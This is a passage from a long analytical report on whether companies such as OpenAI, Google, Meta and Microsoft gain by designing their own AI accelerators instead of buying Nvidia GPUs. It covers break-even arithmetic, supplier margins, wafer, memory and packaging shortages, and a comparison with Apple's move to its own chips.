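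Suppose the fixed cost is $1 billion, a merchant chip sells for $40,000, the company's own chip costs $15,000, and 1.2 of them do the work of one merchant chip. The 1.2 chips cost $18,000, so the company saves $22,000 for each merchant chip it replaces. Dividing $1 billion by $22,000 shows that it breaks even after replacing about 45,500 merchant chips, which takes about 54,500 of its own.

The formula leaves out power and the cost of capital. Counting power increases the saving wherever power is scarce. Counting the cost of capital raises the break-even. If the company spends the $1 billion two years before the savings begin and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, it has to recover $1.21 billion, and the break-even rises to 55,000.

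### Checking the inputs

The $1 billion matches the upper figure from Reuters, but it covers only one working version. If a company needed three generations to produce a competitive chip, it would spend $3 billion, and the break-even would rise to about 136,000 merchant chips.

The ratio of 1.2 fits OpenAI's August results, in which a GB300 did the work of 1.2 Jalapeños on DeepSeek R1 and 1.3 on Kimi K2.5.

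Prices are harder to determine. According to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, an analyst on Broadcom's September earnings call calculated that Broadcom would take in $11–12 billion for each gigawatt of chips its customers planned to install. He compared this with about $40 billion for a competitor, presumably Nvidia. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, replied that a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU and that the analyst's comparison supported his point.

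The comparison makes Broadcom look cheaper relative to Nvidia than it is. Tan had just said that his customers might not get all 30 of those gigawatts running in the two years the revenue covers, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt is probably higher than the analyst's figure. Broadcom's revenue also covers only chips and networking, while Nvidia's covers most of the rack.

Finished racks make a better comparison. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was buying 400,000 of Google's Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, racks included. They estimated that a million of these chips would draw slightly over a gigawatt, so the racks cost roughly $25 billion per gigawatt, about 60% of the competitor's $40 billion.

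The two chip costs in the formula must cover the same hardware. With $25,000 for a TPU in its rack and $40,000 for a bare GPU, the saving falls to $10,000 and the break-even rises to 100,000 chips. But at $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40,000 per kilowatt, a GB300 that accounts for about 1.94 kilowatts of its rack's power would cost roughly $78,000 with its share of the rack. The saving is then $48,000 and the break-even 21,000 chips.

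Whether a company's own chip pays depends most on which merchant chip it is compared with. SemiAnalysis found Jalapeño well ahead of Blackwell but almost equal to Rubin in output tokens per dollar. If the company's own chips cost as much per token as the merchant chip, it saves nothing on each token and can't recover the design cost at any volume.

### A delay, a smaller order and a discount

Suppose the company plans to install 120,000 of its own chips, enough to replace 100,000 merchant chips. If everything goes to plan, it saves $2.2 billion and ends up $1.2 billion ahead. The table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

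| Case | Fixed cost | Saving per merchant chip replaced | Break-even (merchant chips) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $1.0 billion | $22,000 | 45,000 | $1.2 billion gain |
| Half the volume | $1.0 billion | $22,000 | 45,000 | $0.1 billion gain |
| One year late | $1.2 billion | $16,000 | 75,000 | Zero |
| Merchant chip 30% cheaper | $1.0 billion | $10,000 | 100,000 | Zero |
| All three | $1.2 billion | $4,000 | 300,000 | $1.05 billion loss |

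Halving the order doesn't change the break-even point, but it cuts the gain by more than 90% because the design cost stays the same.

In the table's late-chip case, the team works another year, at $200 million, and the chip competes with a new GPU that does a third more work for the same $40,000. The company then needs 1.6 of its chips to match one GPU, so its 120,000 chips replace only 75,000 GPUs. That saves $1.2 billion, which equals the cost of the programme. The one-third gain is a cautious guess, because Rubin produced two to four times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell at most speeds.

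A 30% discount on a GPU cuts the saving by 55%, from $22,000 to $10,000. The company can work to avoid a delay or a small order, but Nvidia sets its own prices and can lower them after the company has spent the $1 billion.

### Who collects the margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October. At that margin, Nvidia would spend about $10,000 to make a $40,000 GPU and keep $30,000 for engineers and profit.

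A company with its own chip avoids that margin but usually pays one to a supplier such as Broadcom. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that its chip business had a gross margin of about 76%, then corrected this to 67% during questions. The corrected figure fits the accounts. A 67% margin on $20.8 billion of chip revenue and a 94% margin on $8.8 billion of software revenue add up to $22.2 billion, the gross profit Broadcom reported before share-based pay and acquisition costs.

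The 67% margin also covers networking parts and ordinary chips. Those probably have higher margins than custom accelerators, which contain a lot of memory that Broadcom has to buy. Accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue. If the rest of the chip business had a margin of 75–80%, the margin on accelerators was roughly 58–61%. In late 2025, Baker estimated a margin of 50–55% for the TPU.

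At a 60% margin, the $15,000 chip costs $6,000 to make and Broadcom keeps $9,000. The $22,000 saving per GPU replaced then breaks down as follows:

| | One GPU | 1.2 custom chips | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $10,000 | $7,200 | $2,800 |
| Seller's gross profit | $30,000 | $10,800 | $19,200 |
| Price to the company | $40,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 |

On these assumptions, 87% of the saving is margin that Nvidia no longer collects, and the other 13% comes from a chip that is cheaper to make. Nvidia could therefore eliminate the saving by cutting its price to $18,000, and would still have a gross margin of 44%. It has no reason to cut that far while it can sell everything it makes, but a rival chip would lose its cost advantage if Nvidia chose to accept lower margins to win the order.

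Broadcom isn't a cheap supplier either. Its chip business kept 61% of revenue as operating profit, not counting the cost of share-based pay, while Nvidia as a whole kept 67%. Customers save mainly because Broadcom earns its margin on fewer parts. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches, network cards and cables around the GPU.

They also estimated how the gain from the TPU was shared in 2025. For every dollar that a GB200 costs to own and run, an Ironwood cost Google about 56 cents, including Broadcom's margin, and Google could rent it to an outside customer such as Anthropic for about 70 cents. Google kept the 14-cent difference, and Anthropic saved 30 cents without designing a chip. Ironwood's peak arithmetic and memory speed are about 10% lower than the GB200's, so the saving per unit of work was nearer 22 cents for Anthropic and 38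 for Google.

A large customer can bargain with the partner too. Google now uses MediaTek as well as Broadcom for its TPUs, though changing partners can cause delays. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom was already shipping the TPU 8i while MediaTek's version, the 8t, was behind despite an earlier start. Tan was talking about a competitor, but customers can easily check which chip shipped first. The partner's hold on factory capacity gives a customer another reason to stay.

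### What a credible alternative is worth

A company can gain from an alternative chip that it hardly uses. Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before switching on a single TPU, because Nvidia feared losing the business.

Developing its own chip can help a company negotiate a lower price for GPUs. A company that buys 500,000 GPUs at $40,000 each spends $20 billion. A 5% discount would pay for a $1 billion chip programme even if the company never deployed the chip, and a 30% discount would pay for it six times over. The discount counts only if the threat of switching to the chip produced it, and a supplier won't cut its price much for a customer whose chip plainly doesn't work.

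The actual saving is probably less than 30%. SemiAnalysis itself says Nvidia preferred investing in its customers to cutting prices, because lower margins would have alarmed its shareholders. A lab gives up shares in return for the investment. If Nvidia pays what the shares are worth, the lab has raised money but received no discount. It gains only to the extent that Nvidia pays more than other investors would, or invests when nobody else will.

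Nvidia's accounts show no general price cut. Its gross margin rose slightly from 73.4% a year earlier, while Google, Amazon and Broadcom's customers were installing far more custom chips. Nvidia expects 71–72% for the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A 30% price cut for every customer would have lowered the margin from 75% to about 64%. OpenAI could still have a special deal, because a 30% cut for buyers who make up a tenth of sales would lower the margin by less than one point.

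OpenAI's alternative was a chip Google had designed. A lab that wants a better price from Nvidia can therefore threaten to buy TPUs, Trainium or AMD's GPUs, and needs its own chip only if those threats don't work. If a company has already built a chip, winning a discount from Nvidia makes that chip less worth using. In the table of setbacks, the 30% discount reduced the gain on the company's own 120,000 chips from $1.2 billion to zero. The company would still save money overall if it bought more than 100,000 GPUs at $12,000 off each.

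### Programmes that failed or came late

Tesla built a supercomputer called Dojo around its own chip, to train its driving software on video from cars. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Elon Musk had ordered the team disbanded and that about 20 of its engineers had already left for a start-up. Musk said it made no sense to split Tesla's people between Dojo's chip and the quite different inference chips for its cars and robots. Each design had its own fixed cost, and Tesla could spread Dojo's over far fewer training chips than Google can with its TPU. In January 2026 Musk said the design of the car chip was in good shape and that Tesla would restart work on a third Dojo.

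Microsoft announced its first Maia accelerator in 2023. In June 2025, The Information reported that the next one had been delayed by at least six months, into 2026, and would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. The Information attributed the delay to late design changes, too few staff and high turnover. This is an example of the late-chip row of the table, because a chip that might have done well against the GPUs of its planned launch date had to compete with the next generation.

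Microsoft released that chip as the Maia 200 in January 2026. In October it announced the Maia 300, which it aims to install at gigawatt scale in 2027, according to Peddie's *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (2026). InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends the Maia family to become the main inference system for its own products. Engineers have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that led the Maia 300 announcement.

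Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had dropped an early inference chip after a small test deployment went badly, and had then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Meta has used its later MTIA chips steadily to rank and recommend content, a narrower job than running large language models. Tan said in September that Broadcom would deliver three more generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, and that he expected Meta to install 3 gigawatts of the chips through 2028.

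If a Meta chip and its share of the rack draw 1.25 kilowatts, the same as a Jalapeño, 3 gigawatts can power 2.4 million chips, about 44 times the break-even volume in the worked example. A buyer that large can write off one or two failed designs and still come out ahead if a later one works. Most companies can't, and a lab that needs 100,000 accelerators in total can absorb only one modest setback.

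All three companies kept their services running by continuing to buy Nvidia's GPUs in the meantime. The failures therefore cost them whatever they would have saved on those GPUs, plus the money they spent on design.

### Jalapeño's schedule

OpenAI and SemiAnalysis give different figures for how long Jalapeño took because they start counting at different points. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes this is the fastest cycle for any advanced chip of its kind. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. The longer figure is more useful to a company planning its own chip, since it will have to hire a team too.

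Both figures stop at tape-out, in late 2025, well before the chip does any paid work:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring and early design |
| Late 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | Engineering samples run models in the lab |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results; a revised version is in production |
| End of 2026 | First systems due in data centres |
| 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts planned |

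The programme will take about three years from first hiring to large numbers of working chips if it keeps to this plan. Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter to 2 August. But SemiAnalysis wrote later in August that it would be some time before OpenAI had more than engineering samples, so the first shipments were probably samples or very small batches.

OpenAI also had help from Broadcom, which supplied the networking besides its usual part in the design, and from Celestica, an electronics manufacturer that handled boards and racks. OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the design. Broadcom's ready-made circuits must account for some of the speed, and any other customer can pay for those. It's unclear how much the models contributed, since OpenAI hasn't said how long the work would have taken without them.

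In September, Tan said that Jalapeño's successor was close to tape-out, about a year after the original, and that work on a third chip had begun. He expects OpenAI to install more than 5 gigawatts of the first two in 2028. OpenAI itself aims for 10 gigawatts on custom chips by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*.

Volume is therefore unlikely to be the problem. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would power about a million chips at 1.25 kilowatts each, and the 54,500 chips needed to break even in the example would use less than 70 megawatts. But most of those million chips will arrive when OpenAI could be buying Rubin instead, and the example's $22,000 saving is measured against Blackwell. If Jalapeño's cost per token stays level with Rubin's, deploying more of the chips won't save OpenAI more money.

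## Securing wafers, memory and packaging

The break-even calculation assumed that a company could buy as many GPUs, and make as many chips of its own, as it could afford. In 2026 it could do neither, because Nvidia's GPUs and nearly all large custom chips depend on the same few suppliers, and those suppliers can't keep up with orders.

### From the lithography machine to the rack

Factories print circuits on a wafer with light, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dylan Patel*, 2026) that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs takes about two million EUV exposures, or a year's work for about 3.5 machines. He expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, which would occupy about 70 machines for a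 year if all of it were Rubin.

TSMC runs these machines in factories that take more than two years to build. Its most advanced processes are called 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both were in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple still dominated the allocation. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had gained 3-nanometre capacity because it was sending more AI designs to TSMC.

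Nvidia more likely has a majority of the 3-nanometre capacity used for AI chips than a majority of all 3-nanometre capacity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March that early orders had secured it a majority of the total. But another SemiAnalysis estimate, which Dwarkesh Patel quoted to Jensen Huang in April, was that all AI chips together would use 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Both can be true in 2026 only if all other companies' AI chips use less than a tenth of the output.

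SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary memory, so the memory makers can increase HBM output quickly only by making less memory for PCs and phones. This has affected Nvidia's own consumer business, where high memory prices slowed PC sales in the July quarter. New memory factories take years to build, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

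Advanced packaging mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on one base, so data travels only a short distance. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and estimates of its capacity keep rising. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its estimate for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk in July of 200,000 or more for 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest translated from a Taiwanese news site, gives 260,000 for 2028.

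New packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, much less time than a new factory takes to build. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Some buyers are turning to other packaging companies, such as Amkor, or to Intel, which has its own packaging technology. These companies add capacity, but a chip designed for one kind of packaging may need new engineering work to move to another.

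Each package also needs a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. Nvidia announced in November that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the new capacity by the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

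Electronics manufacturers then assemble boards and racks. Foxconn does this for Nvidia, and Celestica for OpenAI's Jalapeño. This stage is probably the easiest to expand, since it needs none of the machines that limit the earlier stages. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the hardest shortage was of plumbers and electricians to install the racks.

### What Nvidia has reserved

In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel said Nvidia's latest filings showed almost $100 billion of purchase commitments, and asked Huang whether the company's control of scarce parts was its real moat. Huang said the commitments would be hard for anyone else to match. He added that suppliers also invest without a contract because they know Nvidia can sell whatever they make. He doubted that anyone would build a supply chain for a chip that sells in small numbers.

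Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* put the commitments at $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in late July, with most of the increase coming from memory. Nvidia has to pay $92 billion of the July total by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year and $88 billion in the year after that.

The goods Nvidia sold in the July quarter cost it $24 billion, or $96 billion at a yearly rate. The $87 billion would cover about 90% of a year's supplies if sales stayed flat. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 70% in that year, so it still has to secure a large part of what it needs.

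Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Nvidia had commitments of $390 billion in November, or $540 billion counting those to customers. The $390 billion is probably comparable with July's $366 billion, which includes cloud services, leases, investments and capital spending, rather than with July's $279 billion, which doesn't. With customer agreements and guarantees, the July total was about $530 billion. If $366 billion is the right comparison, commitments grew by about 7% in the autumn, which is slow after the summer's jump.

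Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying "effectively denies its rivals access" to enough capacity. The article overstates the summer's increase, giving almost $250 billion where Nvidia's own figures show $160 billion for supplies. Amazon's extra wafers also count against the claim, as does Morgan Stanley's forecast that Nvidia's share of CoWoS will fall in 2027 as AMD packages more processors for AI agents, reported by Yang (2026) in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. Nvidia's purchases make it harder for rivals to get capacity but don't shut them out.

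They also carry a risk for Nvidia, which has to pay for the memory even if demand for its GPUs drops. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt the strategy was sustainable before he left the company. Nvidia announced his resignation in November.

Nvidia also reserves sites for its chips. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The campus will hold only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions, so OpenAI mostly can't install its own chip there.

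### When buyers can't get GPUs

The case for custom chips in the last section was that they cost less than GPUs. In a shortage, a company may want its own chip even if it costs more, because it would otherwise have no chips.

In November 2025, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). By March 2026, according to Dylan Patel, Oracle and CoreWeave had already sold all the Blackwell capacity they would switch on that quarter, and some cloud providers were behind on promised deliveries. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that computing power was the only thing limiting the growth of the leading labs (Fortune, 2026). Kress has an interest in selling GPUs, but the labs' purchases support her claim.

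Anthropic ran short of computing capacity because it had ordered too little. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had signed contracts cautiously because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed. Revenue then grew much faster than planned. He estimated that if Anthropic added $6 billion of yearly revenue every month for ten months, serving the extra customers would take about $40 billion of computing a year. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, that is four gigawatts on top of what it already ran. The company had to turn to providers it would once have avoided, or let cloud companies serve Claude for a share of the revenue.

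Dylan Patel said some labs had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent H100s on two- to three-year contracts, even though Nvidia had already replaced the H100 with Blackwell. He put the cost of owning an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. Old hardware normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, so the high price is good evidence that buyers wanted any chip they could get.

At those figures, an H100 earns its owner $1.00 an hour above cost, or $8,760 a year if it is always rented. Suppose a company designs a chip that matches the H100 in output and running cost. A hundred thousand of them would be worth $876 million a year more than they cost, which would repay a $1 billion design programme in about 14 months, even with no lead in tokens per watt.

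The calculation works only if the company can get the chips made and rents are still high when they arrive. Some large buyers deal with the risk by ordering Nvidia GPUs as well as using custom chips. Amazon has its own Trainium chips but also plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to the investment site INDmoney. For ordinary companies, an analyst at SiliconANGLE recommended multi-year contracts for specified quantities, with Blackwell as the agreed substitute if Rubin runs short. He wrote that a firm contract is worth far more than a small discount in a tight market.

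### Whether a custom chip adds any supply

Jalapeño depends on the same constrained supplies as Nvidia's GPUs. Like Rubin, it uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and HBM4, and its HBM has to be packaged with the processor in the same way. If TSMC moves a thousand wafers from Rubin to Jalapeño, the total supply of wafers doesn't increase. If Nvidia would have sold the GPUs made from those wafers to other buyers, OpenAI gains the capacity that those buyers lose.

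A company can therefore get more computing from its own chip in two ways. It can secure an allocation that Nvidia wouldn't otherwise have used to make chips for that company, or its chip can produce more tokens than Nvidia's from each wafer, HBM stack or package.

Chip design partners may now be useful mainly for the supply they have reserved. MBI Deep Dives cites an interview with a Google employee who thinks Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell matter mostly because they reserved TSMC capacity and memory before everyone else. Without those reservations, he said, the big cloud companies would do all the co-design themselves. He expects them to eventually deal directly with TSMC, though he still saw some value in Broadcom's memory circuits and Marvell's chip-to-chip links.

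The claim is third-hand, since the newsletter got it from an investor's post, and Google gains from making its partners sound replaceable. But Amazon's chip unit has secured its own 3-nanometre capacity, which is some evidence that a large enough buyer doesn't need a partner's place in the queue. If the employee is right, part of Broadcom's margin is a fee for that place and should shrink once capacity is easy to get. A smaller lab would find it harder than Amazon to buy from TSMC directly, because it has fewer chips to order and no record of paying for them.

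A chip that relies on SRAM, as Frozen v2 reportedly will, avoids HBM and its packaging but needs much more processor silicon, so it helps only if memory and packaging are scarcer than wafers. Another factory would help whichever is scarcer. Anthropic's early talks with Samsung are relevant because Samsung makes both processors and HBM and wouldn't have to take the wafers from TSMC's other customers.

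### Tokens per wafer

A company limited by wafer supply should choose the chip that produces the most tokens per wafer, and one limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should compare chips by tokens per HBM stack. Either measure can rank two chips differently than tokens per watt does.

In the section on electricity, chip A produced 1.2 units of output at 1.4 kilowatts, and chip B produced 1.0 unit at 0.7 kilowatts. Suppose chip B saves power by spreading the work over more silicon and running it slowly. It has two large processor dies (rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer) and six HBM stacks, while chip A has one large die and eight stacks. A standard wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size, and this example assumes that all of them work.

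| Measure | Chip A | Chip B | Better chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per kilowatt | 0.86 | 1.43 | B, by 67% |
| Output per HBM stack | 0.15 | 0.17 | B, by 11% |
| Output per wafer | 72 | 30 | A, by 140% |

The better chip to build depends on which input runs out first. For example, a company that had secured 1,000 wafers and 400,000 HBM stacks would have enough wafers for 60,000 of chip A or 30,000 of chip B, and enough HBM for 50,000 of chip A or about 67,000 of chip B.

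| Power available | Output with chip A | What runs out first | Output with chip B | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 17,100 | Power | 28,600 | Power |
| 35 MW | 30,000 | Power | 30,000 | Wafers |
| 60 MW | 51,400 | Power | 30,000 | Wafers |
| 100 MW | 60,000 | HBM | 30,000 | Wafers |

With 20 megawatts, chip B, the more efficient chip, produces two-thirds more tokens than chip A. With 60 megawatts, chip A produces more, by an even larger factor, because the company can't make enough of chip B to use all its power. Chip B needs four times as many wafers as chip A to fill the same site.

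The same trade-off applies to a single chip at different power settings. *The Joule Point* gives an example in which about 5,500 A100s at reduced power served 50% more requests than 2,500 at full power, but each card served about a third fewer (1.5 × 2,500 ÷ 5,500 = 0.68). An operator with spare power but too few cards should run them at full power. Dylan Patel argues that chip designers can likewise get more tokens from the same wafer by putting more watts through each square millimetre, with better cooling to remove the heat.

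OpenAI's published results don't show how Jalapeño compares with other chips in tokens per wafer. On DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño package produced 17% fewer tokens than one GB300, which contains two large processor dies. If Jalapeño has a single die of similar size, it produces about 1.7 times as many tokens per wafer as GB300. If it has two, it produces 17% fewer, and OpenAI would be using more wafers per token to save power. Comparing the two chips in a wafer shortage requires the die count and the share of dies that work, which tables of tokens per kilowatt don't include.

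### How long the shortage could last

In April, Huang forecast that no chip bottleneck, including the supply of EUV machines, would last more than two or three years. He thought ASML would build the machines as soon as TSMC asked for them. "Once you can build one, you can build ten," he said. He added that better chips and algorithms would get more out of whatever capacity there was.

Dylan Patel disagrees about lithography. He thinks ASML can't expand quickly because its machines are so complex, and that EUV will be the final limit on AI computing once factories and memory have caught up. He worries much less than Huang about power because he expects developers to get it from many kinds of generator.

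If AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output rises from 60% to 86%, AI chips get 43% more wafers without TSMC building anything, by taking capacity from phone and PC chips. After that, pushing out every other customer would add only another 16%. Growth from 2028 therefore has to come from new factories, which need new EUV machines. Huang may be right that each of these takes two or three years to build, but if demand grows faster than capacity, the shortage will continue even if every supplier delivers on time.

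In April, Huang said that suppliers had doubled CoWoS packaging capacity several times in two years and that it was now "in fairly good shape". In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September. AsiaAI.FYI expects the bottleneck to last through at least 2028, which would make it more than four years long. Growth from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 in 2027 would be 54%. That is less than the 70% revenue growth Nvidia expects, although higher prices and outside packagers could cover part of the difference.

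The evidence on packaging favours Dylan Patel's caution, but it doesn't prove his end-of-decade forecast about EUV.

Jalapeño will have taken about three years to go from first hiring to chips in large numbers. At that pace, a programme started in December 2026 would deliver in late 2029. If Huang is right, the wafer shortage that prompted the programme will be over by then, and the chip will have to beat its rivals on cost or tokens per watt. A design that uses extra silicon to save power will be the wrong one if Patel is right.

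### Chinese companies under export controls

US export rules create a different kind of shortage by barring Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies at any price. Sales of its older Hopper GPUs to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter, and in its forecast for the next quarter Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres.

Chinese labs therefore turn to domestic accelerators such as Huawei's, even when these produce fewer tokens per watt. ASML can't sell EUV machines to China either, so Chinese factories print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which adds steps for each wafer. Dylan Patel thinks China could scale up its own supply chain by 2030. DeepSeek sized parts of its V4 model partly for a Huawei chip, so Chinese labs are already adapting some of their software to hardware they probably would not have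 picked if they could buy Rubin.

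## Judging the comparison with Apple and other device makers

People who expect custom AI chips to bring a lasting advantage usually point to Apple. TechRadar's *OpenAI is copying Apple’s biggest competitive advantage* argues that OpenAI has adopted Apple's strategy of designing both the processor and the software that runs on it, and that this strategy made Apple one of the world's most valuable companies.

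Apple is a useful test case because it has switched both to and from a merchant chip supplier. In 2005 it gave up a processor built largely for its own computers and turned to Intel, and in 2020 it dropped Intel for chips of its own design. Both times it gave performance per watt as a main reason.

### The move to Intel

In 2005 Macs ran on PowerPC processors made by IBM and Freescale. In 2003 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had promised a 3-gigahertz version of IBM's G5 within a year, but it never came. Apple also couldn't keep a G5 cool enough for a laptop.

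In June 2005, Jobs forecast to developers that from mid-2006 PowerPC would offer 15 units of performance per watt and Intel 70. The hardware site AnandTech (2005) pointed out that AMD's chips were well ahead of Intel's per watt at the time, but Apple was choosing a supplier based on how fast it expected the chips to improve. In Apple's announcement (2005), Jobs said Intel had "the strongest processor roadmap by far".

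Apple's later figures roughly matched the forecast of a 4.7-fold gain. Low End Mac's *Macworld Expo 2006 Keynote* (2006) lists performance per watt as 0.23 for the G5, 0.27 for the older G4 and 1.05 for Intel's Core Duo, which is 4.6 times the G5's figure and 3.9 times the G4's.

PowerPC fell behind partly because Apple bought so few of the chips. It sold about 4.5 million Macs in its 2005 financial year, and IBM reportedly doubted that it could profit from a processor for such a small market. Intel could spread its design costs over most of the world's PCs.

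Apple could leave PowerPC quickly because it controlled the operating system. According to AnandTech, Apple had compiled every release of Mac OS X for both PowerPC and Intel for five years, and the makers of Mathematica, a large technical program, got it running on an Intel Mac in two hours. Apple moved the whole Mac line to Intel in 210 days.

### From the iPhone to the M1

In 2008 Apple bought P.A. Semi, a small chip company, and put its engineers to work on phone processors. Apple released the A4, the first processor under its own name, in 2010. The A4 used a core designed by Arm, a British company that licenses its designs. Apple introduced a core of its own design in 2012.

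By 2020 Apple's phone core was fast enough for a computer. AnandTech found that the M1, Apple's first Mac processor, used the same fast cores as that year's iPhone 12, running at 3.2 gigahertz instead of 3.0. iPhone sales had therefore paid for most of the design. If a new core costs $1 billion (an invented figure) and Apple sells 200 million iPhones a year, the cost is $5 per phone. Spread over 20 million Macs alone, it would be $50 per Mac.

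Apple (2020) claimed the best processor performance per watt in the world, based on its own tests of preproduction machines against rivals it didn't name. Apple's chart, as reported in MacStories' *Apple Unveils New M1 Apple Silicon Chip for Macs*, shows the M1 running twice as fast as a recent PC laptop chip at 10 watts and matching that chip's top speed on a quarter of the power. By those figures, the M1's lead in performance per watt was twofold at 10 watts and fourfold at the PC chip's top speed, because a processor uses disproportionately more power as it approaches its top speed. The leads of the AI chips earlier in this report also depended on where they were measured.

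Independent tests confirmed a large gain over the Intel Macs. The table combines test results from Notebookcheck's *Apple MacBook Air 2020 M1 Entry Review* and Tom's Guide's *MacBook M1 benchmarks are in* with power figures from Apple's *Mac mini power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information*.

| Measure | Intel Mac | M1 Mac | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench 5 score, all cores, MacBook Air | 2,028 to 2,881 | 7,578 | Notebookcheck |
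| Converting a 4K film, MacBook Air | 27 min 10 s | 9 min 15 s | Tom's Guide |
| Web browsing on a 49.9 watt-hour battery, MacBook Air | 10.3 hours | 16 hours | Notebookcheck |
| Power at the socket, processor fully loaded, Mac mini | 122 W | 39 W | Apple |

Notebookcheck also found that the M1 Air drew about as much power from the socket as the Intel Airs, so its Geekbench score per watt was very roughly 2.6 to 3.7 times theirs. Browsing time on battery rose by only 55%, because the screen uses much of a laptop's energy in light use.

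The comparison with Intel makes Apple's design look slightly better than it is. TSMC made the M1 on its new 5-nanometre process, while Intel made the chip in the old MacBook Air on its own 10-nanometre process, and none of these tests shows how much of the gain came from manufacturing and how much from design. The Intel processor in the Mac mini was also a desktop part, designed with less regard for power use.

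AnandTech's tests included chips from AMD, a stronger competitor. A single M1 core roughly matched AMD's newest desktop core, while the whole Mac mini drew 7–8 watts above idle, against more than 49 for AMD. With all cores busy, some AMD laptop chips were faster on whole-number calculations but used more power. AnandTech found that Apple's compiler switched on an optimisation by default that greatly raised the M1's score on one test. AMD's score also improved when the testers turned it on. Apple's control of the compiler makes its computers faster but harder to compare fairly.

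Apple's chips also give a cleaner measure of the effect of specialisation, because they contain both a GPU and a block built only for AI calculations, made on the same process. *Apple Neural Engine*, a technical study from June 2026, finds that the AI block does 2 to 14 times as much work per watt as the M1's GPU.

The widest gap was on convolutions, an operation used in image recognition. On a large matrix multiplication, which is closer to what a language model does, the advantage was fourfold, although the GPU finished in half the time. The M1's GPU lacks the matrix units that Nvidia builds into its GPUs, so a custom AI chip's advantage over Nvidia's GPUs is likely to be smaller.

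### How long the lead lasted, and why

Apple's lead was still large a year after the M1. In 2021 Apple claimed that its next Mac chips were 1.7 times as fast as an eight-core PC chip at the same power, and could match the PC chip's top speed using 70% less power.

By 2026 Intel had closed part of Apple's efficiency lead. AkitaOnRails' *Intel's Comeback* (2026), a blog post that uses Notebookcheck's measurements, compares Intel's best laptop chip with Apple's. On one core, Apple's M5 is still 2.5 times as efficient, at 13.1 points per watt to Intel's 5.17. With all cores busy and power capped at 20 watts, Intel's chip scores 24.6 points per watt and Apple's slightly older M4 scores 24.8. Intel needed a little over five years to close that all-core gap.

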